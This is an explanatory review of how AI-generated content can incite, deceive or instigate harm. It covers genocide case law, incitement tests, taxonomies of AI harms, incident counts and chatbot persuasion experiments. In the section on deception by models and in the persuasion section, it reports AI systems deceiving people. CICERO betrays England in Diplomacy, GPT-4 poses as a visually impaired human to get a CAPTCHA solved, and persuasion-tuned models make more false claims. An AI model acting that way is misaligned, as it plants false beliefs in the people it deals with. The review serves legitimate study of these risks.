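# Incitement, deception and instigation by AI-generated content: the evidence, the risk categories and the safeguards

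## What counts as incitement, deception or instigation?

Generative AI models produce text, images, audio and video on request, cheaply and in bulk. The term *generated content* covers all of this output, whether or not it is false. Some of it could stir up violence, lead people to believe falsehoods, or push someone into hurting others. Researchers studying these dangers draw on genocide and free speech law, studies of the rhetoric that comes before massacres, and newer work on deceptive behaviour in AI systems.

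Incitement and instigation both have a body of case law. In 1994 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* printed articles urging genocide against the Tutsi minority, and judges convicted its editor, Hassan Ngeze, of incitement. During the same genocide, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a party leader, told militiamen at roadblocks to stop and kill the Tutsi who came there. They did so, and the judges held that he had instigated genocide. Both findings appear in the *Summary of Judgement* (2007) that the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR), a United Nations court, issued when it decided the two men's appeals. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) recounts a recent case of deception by a machine, in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 pretended to be a human with impaired sight to get a person to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

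*Incitement* is public content that calls for violence or hatred, or inflames an audience towards either, whether or not violence follows. *Deception* means causing people to hold false beliefs, about events or about who is speaking, to serve some goal. *Instigation* means prompting a harmful act that then takes place, even if the content never openly calls for it.

These are working categories, and they overlap. Suppose someone posts a fabricated video of a massacre and demands revenge. The poster has deceived and incited viewers, and if one of them takes revenge because of the video, the poster has also instigated the attack. The terms also come from different frameworks. The Rwanda tribunal's statute includes incitement and instigation but no offence of deception, while Park and colleagues define deception but do not address the other two.

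### Incitement and instigation in law

The judges distinguished incitement from instigation in the appeal of Ngeze, Barayagwiza and Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of Rwanda's hate radio station. The IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work, published a digest of the rulings, *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*. Direct and public incitement to genocide is an inchoate crime, which means it is complete and punishable as soon as someone utters or publishes the words, even if no one acts on them. An instigator shares responsibility for somebody else's crime, so a court can convict only if that crime took place and the instigator contributed substantially to it. Incitement to genocide must also be direct and public, whereas a person can instigate in private.

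States chose this arrangement deliberately. During the drafting of the Genocide Convention in 1948, the United States proposed dropping incitement from the list of punishable acts, but delegations rejected this by 27 votes to 16. Many of those opposed said they wanted to be able to step in before any killing began.

The distinction between instigation and incitement affected the outcome of the appeal over the newspaper *Kangura*. The appeal judges found no proof beyond reasonable doubt that the paper had contributed significantly to acts of genocide, so the charge that it had instigated the killing failed. But they upheld Ngeze's conviction for incitement through the paper. In the full ICTR judgment, *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*, they relied on three articles from 1994, two of which he had written.

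Instigation is harder to prove. According to the IRMCT's *Instigating*, a companion digest, the prosecution must show that the accused prompted the act, and either intended the crime or knew that it was substantially likely. It need not show that the crime would not have happened without the accused. François Karera had told militiamen that a certain man was an "Inyenzi", a hostile name for Tutsi, and had ordered them to arrest him; they later killed the man. In 2009 the appeal judges overturned Karera's conviction for instigating that murder, because the trial court had not explained how a label and an order to arrest amounted to prompting a killing.

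Whether a call is "direct" depends on its audience. The judges accepted that a coded phrase can be a direct appeal if its intended hearers understand it at once, and they took the culture and the nuances of the Kinyarwanda language into account. Words that remain ambiguous even in context cannot support a conviction, and neither can hate speech that stops short of calling for genocide. Judge Theodor Meron, dissenting in part, thought his colleagues had failed to respect that limit when they let non-criminal hate speech count towards a conviction for persecution, because in his view "expression which is not criminalized is protected".

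Lawyers also disagree about how to distinguish incitement from instigation. The legal scholar Schabas (2008) argued that the "direct and public" offence exists for cases where no genocide follows, and that once genocide has taken place the correct charge is plain incitement, which may be indirect or private. The tribunal did not follow that reading when it convicted Ngeze and others of the "direct and public" offence, although genocide had taken place. The wording of its statute makes the distinction harder to draw, because the English text has "instigated" where the equally authoritative French text has "incité", and the judges have called the two words synonyms.

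Outside genocide law, tests for incitement vary a good deal, and the American one is among the most protective of speakers. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that, if the government went on suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio's courts had fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison. The justices held that a state may punish advocacy of force or law-breaking only if the speaker intends it to produce imminent lawless action and it is likely to do so. Fornieri points out in a commentary on the case, also titled *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, that the Klan leader's conditional phrasing fell short of an immediate call for violence.

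International human rights law reaches further. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights obliges states to prohibit "advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred" when it amounts to incitement, and the incitement may be to discrimination or hostility as well as to violence. Because so broad a clause invites abuse, experts whom the UN human rights office had convened in Rabat in 2012 proposed a threshold for criminal cases. The OHCHR's *Report of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2013) sets out the six factors of this Rabat Plan of Action:

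- **Context:** the social and political situation in which the speech appeared.
- **Speaker:** the person's or organisation's standing with that audience.
- **Intent:** negligence and recklessness do not suffice, and neither does merely circulating material.
- **Content and form:** how provocative and direct the speech was, its style, and the arguments in it.
- **Extent:** how far, how often and in what quantity it spread, and whether the audience had the means to act on it.
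- **Likelihood, including imminence:** a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group, by a fairly direct route. The action itself need not occur.

A statement has to meet all six criteria before it amounts to a crime, according to Faith4Rights' *Threshold test* (2022), a one-page guide to the plan.

Generated content fits some items on this list better than others. If a user asks a model for a hateful post and publishes it, the intent is the user's, and a court can treat the model much as it would treat a printing press. Intent is harder to establish if a model produces inflammatory material that nobody asked for, because courts have no settled way to ascribe intent to software, and a developer who was merely careless falls below the Rabat threshold. Generated content fits "extent" most easily, because that factor includes quantity and models can produce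 large amounts of content.

Much content meets the working definition of incitement above but is lawful, certainly in the United States. Calling a post incitement in this broad sense describes its effect on an audience and does not imply that anyone committed a crime.

### What makes speech dangerous

Courts use legal tests to decide whom to punish. Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, wanted to help prevent violence, so she started from the effect of speech on listeners. Her organisation's guide, *Dangerous Speech*, defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that an audience will condone or commit violence against members of another group. Condoning matters because even in mass violence few people kill, while many more around them tolerate or encourage the killing.

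To judge how dangerous a message is, an analyst who knows the language and the society looks at its content, audience, context, speaker and medium. Benesch and her colleagues call certain recurring themes hallmarks. For example, speakers compare a group to vermin or disease, warn that it threatens the purity of their own group, or claim that it is about to attack. The last of these is called "accusation in a mirror" because the people accused are the intended victims. No hallmark makes a message dangerous by itself, and danger is a matter of degree.

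Of the five elements, only inflammatory content and a susceptible audience are always necessary. The speaker may be unknown, so AI-generated posts from an anonymous account with no reputation can still be dangerous speech. A model can write the inflammatory message, but the audience's readiness to accept it comes from years of fear, rivalry or earlier bloodshed.

Benesch and her colleagues call the framework's result an educated guess, and write that outsiders can almost never know that speech caused a particular act of violence. Benesch noticed the hallmarks in rhetoric that had preceded major violence, so those examples cannot show how often similar rhetoric circulates without violence following. The hallmarks are better as a reason to look closely at a message than as a forecast.

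Dangerous speech need not be false or malicious. According to the guide, it can work equally well whether it is accurate, false or greatly exaggerated. People often pass on frightening messages out of sincere fear. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Defusing Hate* (2016) gives the example of an untrue rumour that a rival group plans to attack. Such a rumour can make violence look like self-defence, even if whoever started it wanted no violence.

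Falsehood and inflammation are separate properties, so a remedy for one may not address the other. A fact-checker can refute a report of an invented atrocity, but cannot refute an accurate report of a real one that someone has chosen and timed to provoke revenge. A song calling for a massacre may incite violence just as effectively when it is openly labelled as AI-generated. Much fabricated content, such as a fake product endorsement, deceives people without inflaming them.

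### Deception by people and deception by models

Generated content can create false beliefs in at least three ways, and only the first two are deception. A person may use a model to deceive others, for example by fabricating a politician's voice or writing posts for people who do not exist. A model may itself behave deceptively towards the person it is dealing with. Or a model may make an error with no goal behind it, as when a chatbot invents a reference and the user believes it.

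Park and colleagues concentrate on the second possibility, which they call learned deception. They define it as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they distinguish it from deepfakes and chatbot errors. A model can meet this definition without having beliefs or desires, as long as it regularly behaves in ways that would be regarded as deception in a human and that make sense as a means to something its training rewarded, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

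Park and colleagues' main example is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal. Meta trained it on a subset of data chosen for truthfulness and described it as largely honest. Park and colleagues read the game records and found that it was not. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend the North Sea, and once England was reassured, it told Germany that they could attack. CICERO had agreed to the invasion before it made the promise, which rules out the explanation that it promised sincerely and later changed course.

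This is good evidence that training can produce deceptive behaviour its designers did not want, but weak evidence about the public at large. *Diplomacy* players expect to be lied to, and the GPT-4 episode involved one person and one puzzle. Deception by a person using AI also calls for a different response from deception that originates in the model. If a person is responsible, a platform can look for false accounts and a court can look for a culprit. Deceptive behaviour in the model itself is for the developer to find in testing, since the user may not know that anything is wrong.

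### From content to harm

Between a model's output and an injury lie four steps. Someone makes the content; it spreads to an audience; some of the audience come to believe it, or to accept the conduct it recommends; and some of those people act. A rough formula shows how the steps combine:

expected harmful acts = items made × people reached per item × share persuaded × share of the persuaded who act

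In an invented example, a thousand posts reach 200 people each, one viewer in a hundred accepts the message, and one in 100,000 of those who accept it acts on it. The expected number of acts is 0.02. Using a model to write ten times as many posts raises this to 0.2 only if the audience per post and the rates of acceptance and action stay the same, and they may not. People have limited attention, so the additional posts may divide much the same audience among them.

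AI makes the first step easier. It helps with part of the second, since a model can write for many accounts at once, but it cannot guarantee followers or a place in anyone's feed. It also makes each attempt at the third step easier, because a model can tailor an argument to one reader and keep answering objections. Experiments are needed to show whether more attempts succeed. Generated content changes the fourth step least, because a person who attacks a neighbour still risks injury and prison.

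The three harms occur at different points along this path. Incitement is complete once the content is public, deception requires that someone believe it, and instigation requires an act. So a count of fake posts, a study of changed opinions and a police file on an attack cannot replace one another as evidence. Countermeasures also apply at different points. The Dangerous Speech Project lists four: persuading people not to produce dangerous speech, limiting its spread, teaching audiences to recognise it, and answering it once it circulates. The first two target production and spread, and the other two target belief.

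Harm is *societal* when it affects a population, or the institutions that population depends on, rather than a few individuals. It can come from a single event with many victims, such as the Rwandan genocide, an extreme case in which between 500,000 and 800,000 people died. It can also build up from effects too small to notice one at a time. If false content changed the votes of one per cent of an electorate of 50 million, half a million votes would change, and hardly any of those voters could say what had influenced them. Park and colleagues expect AI systems to cause this gradual kind of harm by entrenching common misconceptions and by telling people what they want to hear until opinions polarise. They argue that these effects are risks but do not measure them.

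Slow harm can also lead to sudden harm. Benesch and her colleagues describe how people who accept a moderately dangerous message find a worse one less shocking. A witness in the Rwanda trial said that the hate radio had spread petrol through the country "little by little".

Criminal law is poorly suited to harm that accumulates across many publications. The trial court in Ngeze's case had treated incitement as a crime that continued until the genocide was complete, which would have brought years of earlier publications into the case. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that the offence ends when the words are published and that a court must identify the particular texts that amount to incitement. Someone harmed by ten thousand slightly misleading posts, none of them criminal, has no such text to point to. Researchers can detect such harm only by comparing people who saw more of the content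 with people who saw less.

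## How do catalogues of AI harms classify them?

Developers, regulators and researchers have written many catalogues, or taxonomies, of AI harms to help them decide in advance which dangers to test for and to count the harms afterwards. Some sort harms by type of content, others by the user's intent, by victim, or by the causal path from the model to the injury, and several combine these. The choice matters because a danger without its own category is easy to leave out of a test or a count.

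An invented example shows the differences. During a tense street protest, someone uses a video model to make footage of a mosque fire that never happened and posts it as real, with a caption blaming the protesters. Like the fabricated massacre video in the previous section, the post could deceive, incite and instigate at once.

### Sorting by content

A much-cited Google DeepMind list, in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023), puts incitement under toxic content and mass panic under misinformation, and has a further heading for malicious use. The mosque video could go under all three, and testers working on each would look for different things. Those testing for toxic content look for slurs, threats and gore, and the video has none. Those testing for misinformation check whether a model gets facts wrong, but a video generator that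 shows an invented fire has done what its user asked.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (AI 600-1, 2024), a companion to the voluntary framework that the US standards agency released in January 2023, makes a similar split among its 12 risks. Inciting and radicalising material falls under "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content". "Information Integrity" covers content that blurs fact and fiction or could serve large disinformation campaigns, while "Confabulation" covers a model's own confident errors. The mosque video falls under Information Integrity, and with an inflammatory caption it would also fall under Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content.

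Test designers tend to use narrower categories. The 2024 hazard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, applies to general-purpose chatbots. Its 13 categories include violent crimes, hate and elections, but none covers false news in general. A tester using the list would object to the mosque caption if it called for an attack or demeaned a group, but would probably pass a neutrally worded false report of a fire.

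China's rules protect the state as well as individuals and groups. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. They also forbid content that incites separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads false and harmful information. Officials could classify the mosque video as false information, as ethnic hatred, and as harm to national unity and social stability, which the same article of the Measures also names. An accurate post criticising the government could also count as incitement under these rules, but it would not meet the Rabat threshold, which concerns hatred on national, racial or religious grounds.

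*AssurAI* (Lim, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a Korean list of 35 risk factors to organise a test set of 11,480 text, image, video and audio items. One factor, "Sowing Division", suits the mosque video unusually well because it covers content that shows bias towards a faction or encourages conflict within groups, even if nobody mentions violence. The video also fits "Mis/disinformation". Lim and colleagues adapted 30 of the factors from AIR 2024, a catalogue compiled from 8 government and 16 company policies, and chose factors partly for how easily they could build test data. This criterion favours harms that a tester can see in a model's output, although the list includes a few that develop more slowly, such as loss of human agency.

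### Sorting by intent, cause and victim

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) classifies what users do into 10 tactics that exploit a model's abilities and 8 that attack the model itself. The categories are based on earlier literature and 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. The mosque video is "Falsification", the paper's term for fabricated events, places or objects presented as real. If a thousand fake personas repost it, "Sockpuppeting" and "Scaling & Amplification" also apply.

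A poster may use the same tactic for revenge, advertising income or attention, so Marchal and colleagues recorded goals separately where the reporting allowed it. They describe their reading of motives as an educated guess. The most common tactics involved faked human likenesses and falsified evidence, and most cases took little technical skill. The scheme defines misuse as a deliberate act, so it excludes falsehoods that a model produces by mistake.

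*TASRA* (2023), by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, covers only harm on the scale of a whole society. Its decision tree sorts harm by whether anyone is accountable for the technology, whether those people expected a large impact, whether they expected harm, and whether they wanted it. One video is too small for this scheme, but a campaign of such videos would be criminal weaponization if a gang ran it and state weaponization if a government did. If a company knew that its video tool was contributing to riots and kept selling it for the money, the harm would be classed as wilful indifference. Harm to which hundreds of firms and users each contribute a little, with nobody in charge, counts as diffusion of responsibility. This last type is close to the slow harm, caused by many people, that criminal law handles badly.

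The MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues, 2024) merges earlier catalogues and classifies each risk by subject and by cause. The mosque video's subject category is disinformation and influence at scale. The causal scheme, described in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The video's causal labels are human, intentional and post-deployment, the same as those for a scam phone call in a cloned voice. Li and colleagues call these causal factors coarse-grained.

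Regrouping a content list by cause can also produce odd results. In a footnote, NIST suggests one way to divide its 12 risks into malfunctions, misuse by humans, and societal or "ecosystem" risks. It puts Information Integrity under misuse and only data privacy, environmental damage and intellectual property in the societal group, although elsewhere in the document it gives disinformation's effect on trust in public institutions as its example of a slow-building risk. Violent content appears only among the malfunctions, as "Dangerous or Violent Recommendations". That category fits a chatbot that recommends violence to its user, but there is no obvious place for a user who has a model write incitement aimed at others. NIST notes that some risks cut across the groups.

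*Seeking Human Security Consensus* (He, Li and colleagues, Nanjing University, 2026) does not force such a choice. It classifies harms by stage in the life of a system, from its training data to its effects on society, and one incident can appear at several stages. It lists "Violence Advocacy" and "Disinformation and Hallucinations" as outputs, and "Societal Panic" and "Information Ecosystem Disruption" as impacts. The mosque video counts as disinformation as soon as it exists, but it counts as societal panic only if frightened people react.

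Li and colleagues added a classification by victim. They separate people who chose to use the system, or who built it, from those who did neither: other individuals, other organisations, communities and society as a whole. The user who made the mosque video is not harmed. The victims are the protesters, who count as a community, or society if the whole city becomes frightened.

| Catalogue | Sorts mainly by | Where the mosque video lands | What would change the entry |
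|---|---|---|---|
| Weidinger and colleagues | Type of harm | Misinformation; malicious use | Incitement adds toxic content |
| NIST | Outcome, object or source of the risk | Information Integrity | An inciting caption adds violent and hateful content |
| MLCommons | Content of a chatbot's reply | Probably nowhere | A call for violence or hatred |
| China's Interim Measures | Forbidden content | False information; ethnic hatred | Officials' view of national unity and stability |
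| Lim and colleagues | Content | Mis/disinformation; Sowing Division | A call for violence adds Violent Acts |
| Marchal and colleagues | The user's tactic | Falsification | Fake accounts add Sockpuppeting |
| Critch and Russell | Accountability and intent | Outside the scheme, as too small | A campaign by a gang or a state |
| MIT repository | Cause and, separately, subject | Human, intentional, post-deployment; disinformation at scale | A model acting without a human's intent |
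| He and colleagues | Stage in the system's life | Disinformation | Public fear adds Societal Panic |
| Li and colleagues | Harm, victim and cause | False beliefs; malicious use; a community or society | Evidence of a political aim |

Most of these catalogues record types of harm but do not set a threshold for when a harm becomes severe. That is the role of developers' severe-risk frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice.

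### What 499 incidents add

Incident reports give some idea of which harms in a catalogue have already occurred. Li and colleagues combined two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently, and settled disagreements by discussion. They gave each incident up to two harms, up to two kinds of victim, and as many causes as applied. When a report did not establish what damage had followed, they coded the worst case they could imagine, so the totals include both actual and possible harm.

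Malicious use was the most common cause (198 incidents), and impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm (108). Most incidents hurt people who had not used the system. An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues, which covered 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, found the reverse. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI, since a deepfake usually harms someone other than its maker.

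They chart how many incidents harmed society but don't give the number, so it can only be roughly estimated from their category counts. Of the 802 harm codes they assigned, 106 are for political or economic harm, including 95 for political manipulation or interference. All but one of those 106 cases affected society. The 106 codes make up about 13% of all codes and, if no incident received more than one of them, cover about a fifth of the 499 incidents. The true share is probably higher, because false beliefs and other harms coded elsewhere can also affect society.

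The numbers are much smaller for violence and unrest. Toxic content, the heading most likely to include incitement, received 48 codes, but incitement is not counted separately. Loss of life received five codes. *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a set of conference slides by Li and Bickersteth, lists "societal destabilization" with a single code.

That single code is weak evidence that destabilisation is rare. Both databases define an incident as one event, and AIAAIC also requires it to be sudden. A fake video that moves the stock market for an afternoon therefore qualifies, but a gradual loss of trust in local news has no date or identifiable victim, so nobody reports it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and chose not to guess at cumulative effects when coding. Reporting bias may also inflate the share of malicious use, because deepfakes make good news stories.

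He and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 1,126 incidents. The most common types were disinformation and hallucinations, impersonation and fraud, and damage to reputations. This collection has much the same limits. It also draws partly on the same two databases and on news reports, so its results do not independently confirm the earlier ones.

In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) built a taxonomy of AI harms from Reddit posts, without starting from any earlier list. They used a language model to filter 5.7 million posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and kept about 575,000 that it classified as describing AI harms or fears of them. By comparison, the AI Incident Database holds just over 1,600 reports. When Rowe and colleagues checked a sample of the selected posts by hand, only 70% were about AI harm. The taxonomy has 12 categories and 47 subcategories,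 and it includes harms that expert lists had overlooked, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation.

The method is also limited for societal harm because it relies on people noticing that something has happened to them. Someone whose opinion of the protesters hardened after watching dozens of fake clips would have no reason to post a complaint on Reddit if they never learned the clips were fake.

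### Volume, timing and context

The main weakness of sorting by content is that the same clip can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it appears, how much similar material is circulating and who is watching. Changing one feature of the mosque example at a time helps show how serious this weakness is.

None of the ten catalogues has a heading for timing in this sense. The fake fire would get the same label if the poster had uploaded it on a quiet day instead of the day of the protest, unless a coder waited to see whether panic followed. The MIT repository records timing only as whether a risk arises before or after a model's deployment. The Rabat threshold for criminal incitement takes more account of timing, since its six factors include the social situation and the imminence of harm.

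Several catalogues cover harm caused by the volume of content. Suppose someone posts a thousand mild AI-generated clips of scuffles and broken windows, none of which would worry a moderator or be blocked by a content filter. Together, the clips could still fall under Marchal and colleagues' "Scaling & Amplification" or He and colleagues' "Information Ecosystem Disruption", which covers masses of low-quality material. NIST's definition of Information Integrity also mentions large-scale campaigns. None of the three gives a quantity at which harm begins. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that even weak items do harm in large quantities because they use up the attention of moderators and of journalists, who have to verify material under time pressure.

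Context is harder for these catalogues to classify. Suppose a mosque really had burned, and someone used a model to translate an accurate report into six languages and posted it to groups already talking of revenge. Nothing in the post is false or hateful, so it doesn't fit under the misinformation or hate headings. But according to the Dangerous Speech Project's guide, accurate messages can also raise the risk of violence. Marchal and colleagues' "Targeting & Personalisation" is the closest category, because it includes translating content to suit different audiences.

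There is still a good practical reason to classify harms by content, which is that developers can filter it. They see the request and the output but seldom where people will watch the video. Weidinger and colleagues accept that context determines whether a capability does harm, so they propose testing at three layers. For misinformation, a capability test checks whether the model produces falsehoods. A test of human interaction checks whether those falsehoods mislead people, for instance when the content carries a label. A test of systemic impact examines effects such as public trust, which also depend on fact-checkers and sharing habits. The protest in the mosque example would matter only at the second and third layers.

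Harms to society are easily lost when a catalogue is turned into a test. He and colleagues began with a taxonomy that included societal panic and damage to the information ecosystem. From their incidents they derived a scale of 12 value categories, which they used to build a benchmark of 266 test cases. Neither heading is among the 12, probably because the benchmark scores a model's outputs, and panic does not show up in an output. Li and colleagues see a similar mismatch in their data, where capability tests mostly address harms to users but deliberate misuse mostly hurts other people.

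### Damage to shared knowledge

Ferrara starts from a taxonomy of personal, financial, informational and socio-technical harms and adds a category, "epistemic and institutional integrity", meaning a society's ability to establish what happened. A fake that belongs in any of the other categories can also damage this ability. When fakes are everywhere and checking takes a lot of resources, he expects people either to believe convincing fabrications or to stop believing anything, including true evidence.

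In the mosque example, this category would cover harms that the others miss. Reporters and police spend hours establishing that there was no fire, and when a mosque later does burn, some residents dismiss the genuine footage. Both can happen even if nobody believed the original video. Ferrara calls the added burden of establishing facts an "epistemic tax", and argues that courts, newsrooms, elections and banks are exposed to it because they rely on kinds of proof that used to be expensive to forge. Corrections are vulnerable too, because they work only if they reach the people who saw the false claim, which is less likely when different groups receive different fakes.

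The proposal deals with the problem of volume better than a content list can, since no single item has to be harmful. It is also very broad. Almost any convincing fake adds to the work of checking, so a researcher who counted every such case would end up counting most of the database again. Ferrara leaves the measurement of "epistemic security" to future research, and chose his cases to illustrate different mechanisms. They show that damaging deceptions occur, but not whether public knowledge as a whole has got worse.

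Existing data help little with that question. The nearest headings in Li and colleagues' study are pollution of the information ecosystem, erosion of trust in public information, and loss of trust in institutions. Together they account for 20 of the 802 codes. The study used databases of single events, which would miss most damage of this kind.

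## How far can a conversation with an AI move people's views and actions?

Randomised experiments can measure gradual changes in belief that incident databases miss. Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to talk with chatbots instructed to change their minds, and a conversation of less than ten minutes often moves opinion by about ten points on a 100-point scale. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes and that argued with them only when an opening arose. The effect was about a tenth as large as that of one openly persuasive conversation.

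### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, researchers recruit paid participants through an online panel such as Prolific, ask how strongly they agree with a statement, and randomly split them into two groups. The treatment group talks with a model instructed to argue for one side, while the control group talks about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone then answers the question again. Because assignment is random, the conversation is the only systematic difference between the groups, and the remaining random error shrinks as the number of participants grows.

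Studies report effects in different units. On a 0–100 agreement scale, a ten-point effect means that the average answer moved ten points, say from 45 to 55, not that ten people in a hundred changed sides. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as signing a petition, it means that ten more people in every hundred signed. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the SD is 25 points, a shift of 5 points is 0.2 SD.

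An intention-to-treat effect is the average effect across everyone assigned to the treatment group, including people who never received the treatment. Including them makes little difference in a paid survey, where nearly everyone has the conversation, but a large difference when people are free to talk about something else.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest project of this kind is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, covered 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The models ranged from some small enough to run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were among the most advanced at the time. Participants had to complete only two turns of conversation to be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

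Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking with it. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message for GPT-4o and 52% more for GPT-4.5, a difference of roughly 3 to 3.5 points. A month after the GPT-4o conversations, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Other studies found little or no advantage for conversation. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) found that chatbots and static text were about equally effective at moderating Americans' views. His two trials had only 811 and 838 participants, though, and trials of that size can easily miss a difference of three points. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with video. In their first experiment, with 5,198 people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants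 should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. It moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved it by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did as well as a newer Claude model on one measure and slightly better on the other. Chatbots may well be more persuasive than a page of text but no more persuasive than a good advertisement.

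Hackenburg and colleagues also varied the models, their training and their instructions to see what made a conversation more persuasive. The average effect across their conditions was 9.4 points, and these changes added to it:

| Change | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer release of GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024) | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
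| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.4 |

Personal information made the messages only slightly more persuasive, which is surprising given how much the public has worried about messages tailored to individuals. Choosing among draft replies made a bigger difference, especially for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. The model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group with modest resources could therefore run a persuasive model without any developer monitoring it.

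The amount of information in the conversation best explains most of these gains. Models tended to be more persuasive under conditions that led them to make more checkable claims, and telling them to use facts worked better than telling them to use stories or appeal to the listener's moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check 466,769 of these claims and rated 81% as accurate. The model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. When they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

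It is unclear whether the false claims were what persuaded people. In one test, researchers told a model to fabricate information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, too little to settle the question. If falsehoods are a by-product of making a model persuasive, people can still end up with false beliefs when nobody set out to lie to them. This closely fits Park and colleagues' definition of learned deception, because a developer who rewards a model for persuasion may also make it less accurate.

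A chatbot's persuasiveness also depends on the topic and on whether the listener suspects bias. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, a chatbot argued for a ballot measure on legalisation, and support among sceptics rose by nearly fifteen points. People tend to have less settled views on such measures than on parties or presidents. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT, and found that a short warning that the chatbot was biased made it less persuasive.

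Most of these models are now more than a year old. Chen, Kalla and Le compared four slightly newer ones in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which Velez and colleagues cite as evidence that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models persuade better than rivals from OpenAI, Google and xAI. In 2026, Velez and colleagues also tested two models in a survey of 1,000 people about universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. One conversation with DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinion by 0.56 SD, and one with Claude Sonnet 5 moved it by 0.82 SD. These results suggest that current chatbots can be very persuasive under survey conditions.

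### From opinions to actions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether a conversation with AI could get people to act, which takes more effort than agreeing with a statement. Their study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, was released in April 2026 and involved 14,779 UK adults. Each participant talked with a model for about seven minutes. For most, the model argued for one of several real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of pigs. The control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to a separate web page and enter a name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed this step.

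In the first of two experiments, the conversation raised the share of participants who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. The second, which used newer models and different persuasion strategies, found an increase of 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, but only by about eight pence. An apparent effect on a dull clicking task that raised money for the organisation depended on one petition, about child poverty.

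The conversations that changed opinions most did not also produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, at 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that let the model combine all the others.

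These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they rest on only eight strategies, whose effects on signing all fell within 7.5 points of one another. That left little variation in signing for a change in attitudes to predict. The results on who responded are more informative. The chatbot changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the signatures came mostly from existing supporters, whom it mobilised to sign.

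A harmful message could therefore leave average opinion unchanged and still get sympathisers to act. However, the actions studied here were easy, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not claim that the same results would hold for more demanding behaviour such as vaccination or dieting.

### Lowering and raising belief in conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a useful test of deception because most are false and some have inspired hostility towards whole groups. Chatbots are fairly good at arguing people out of them. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

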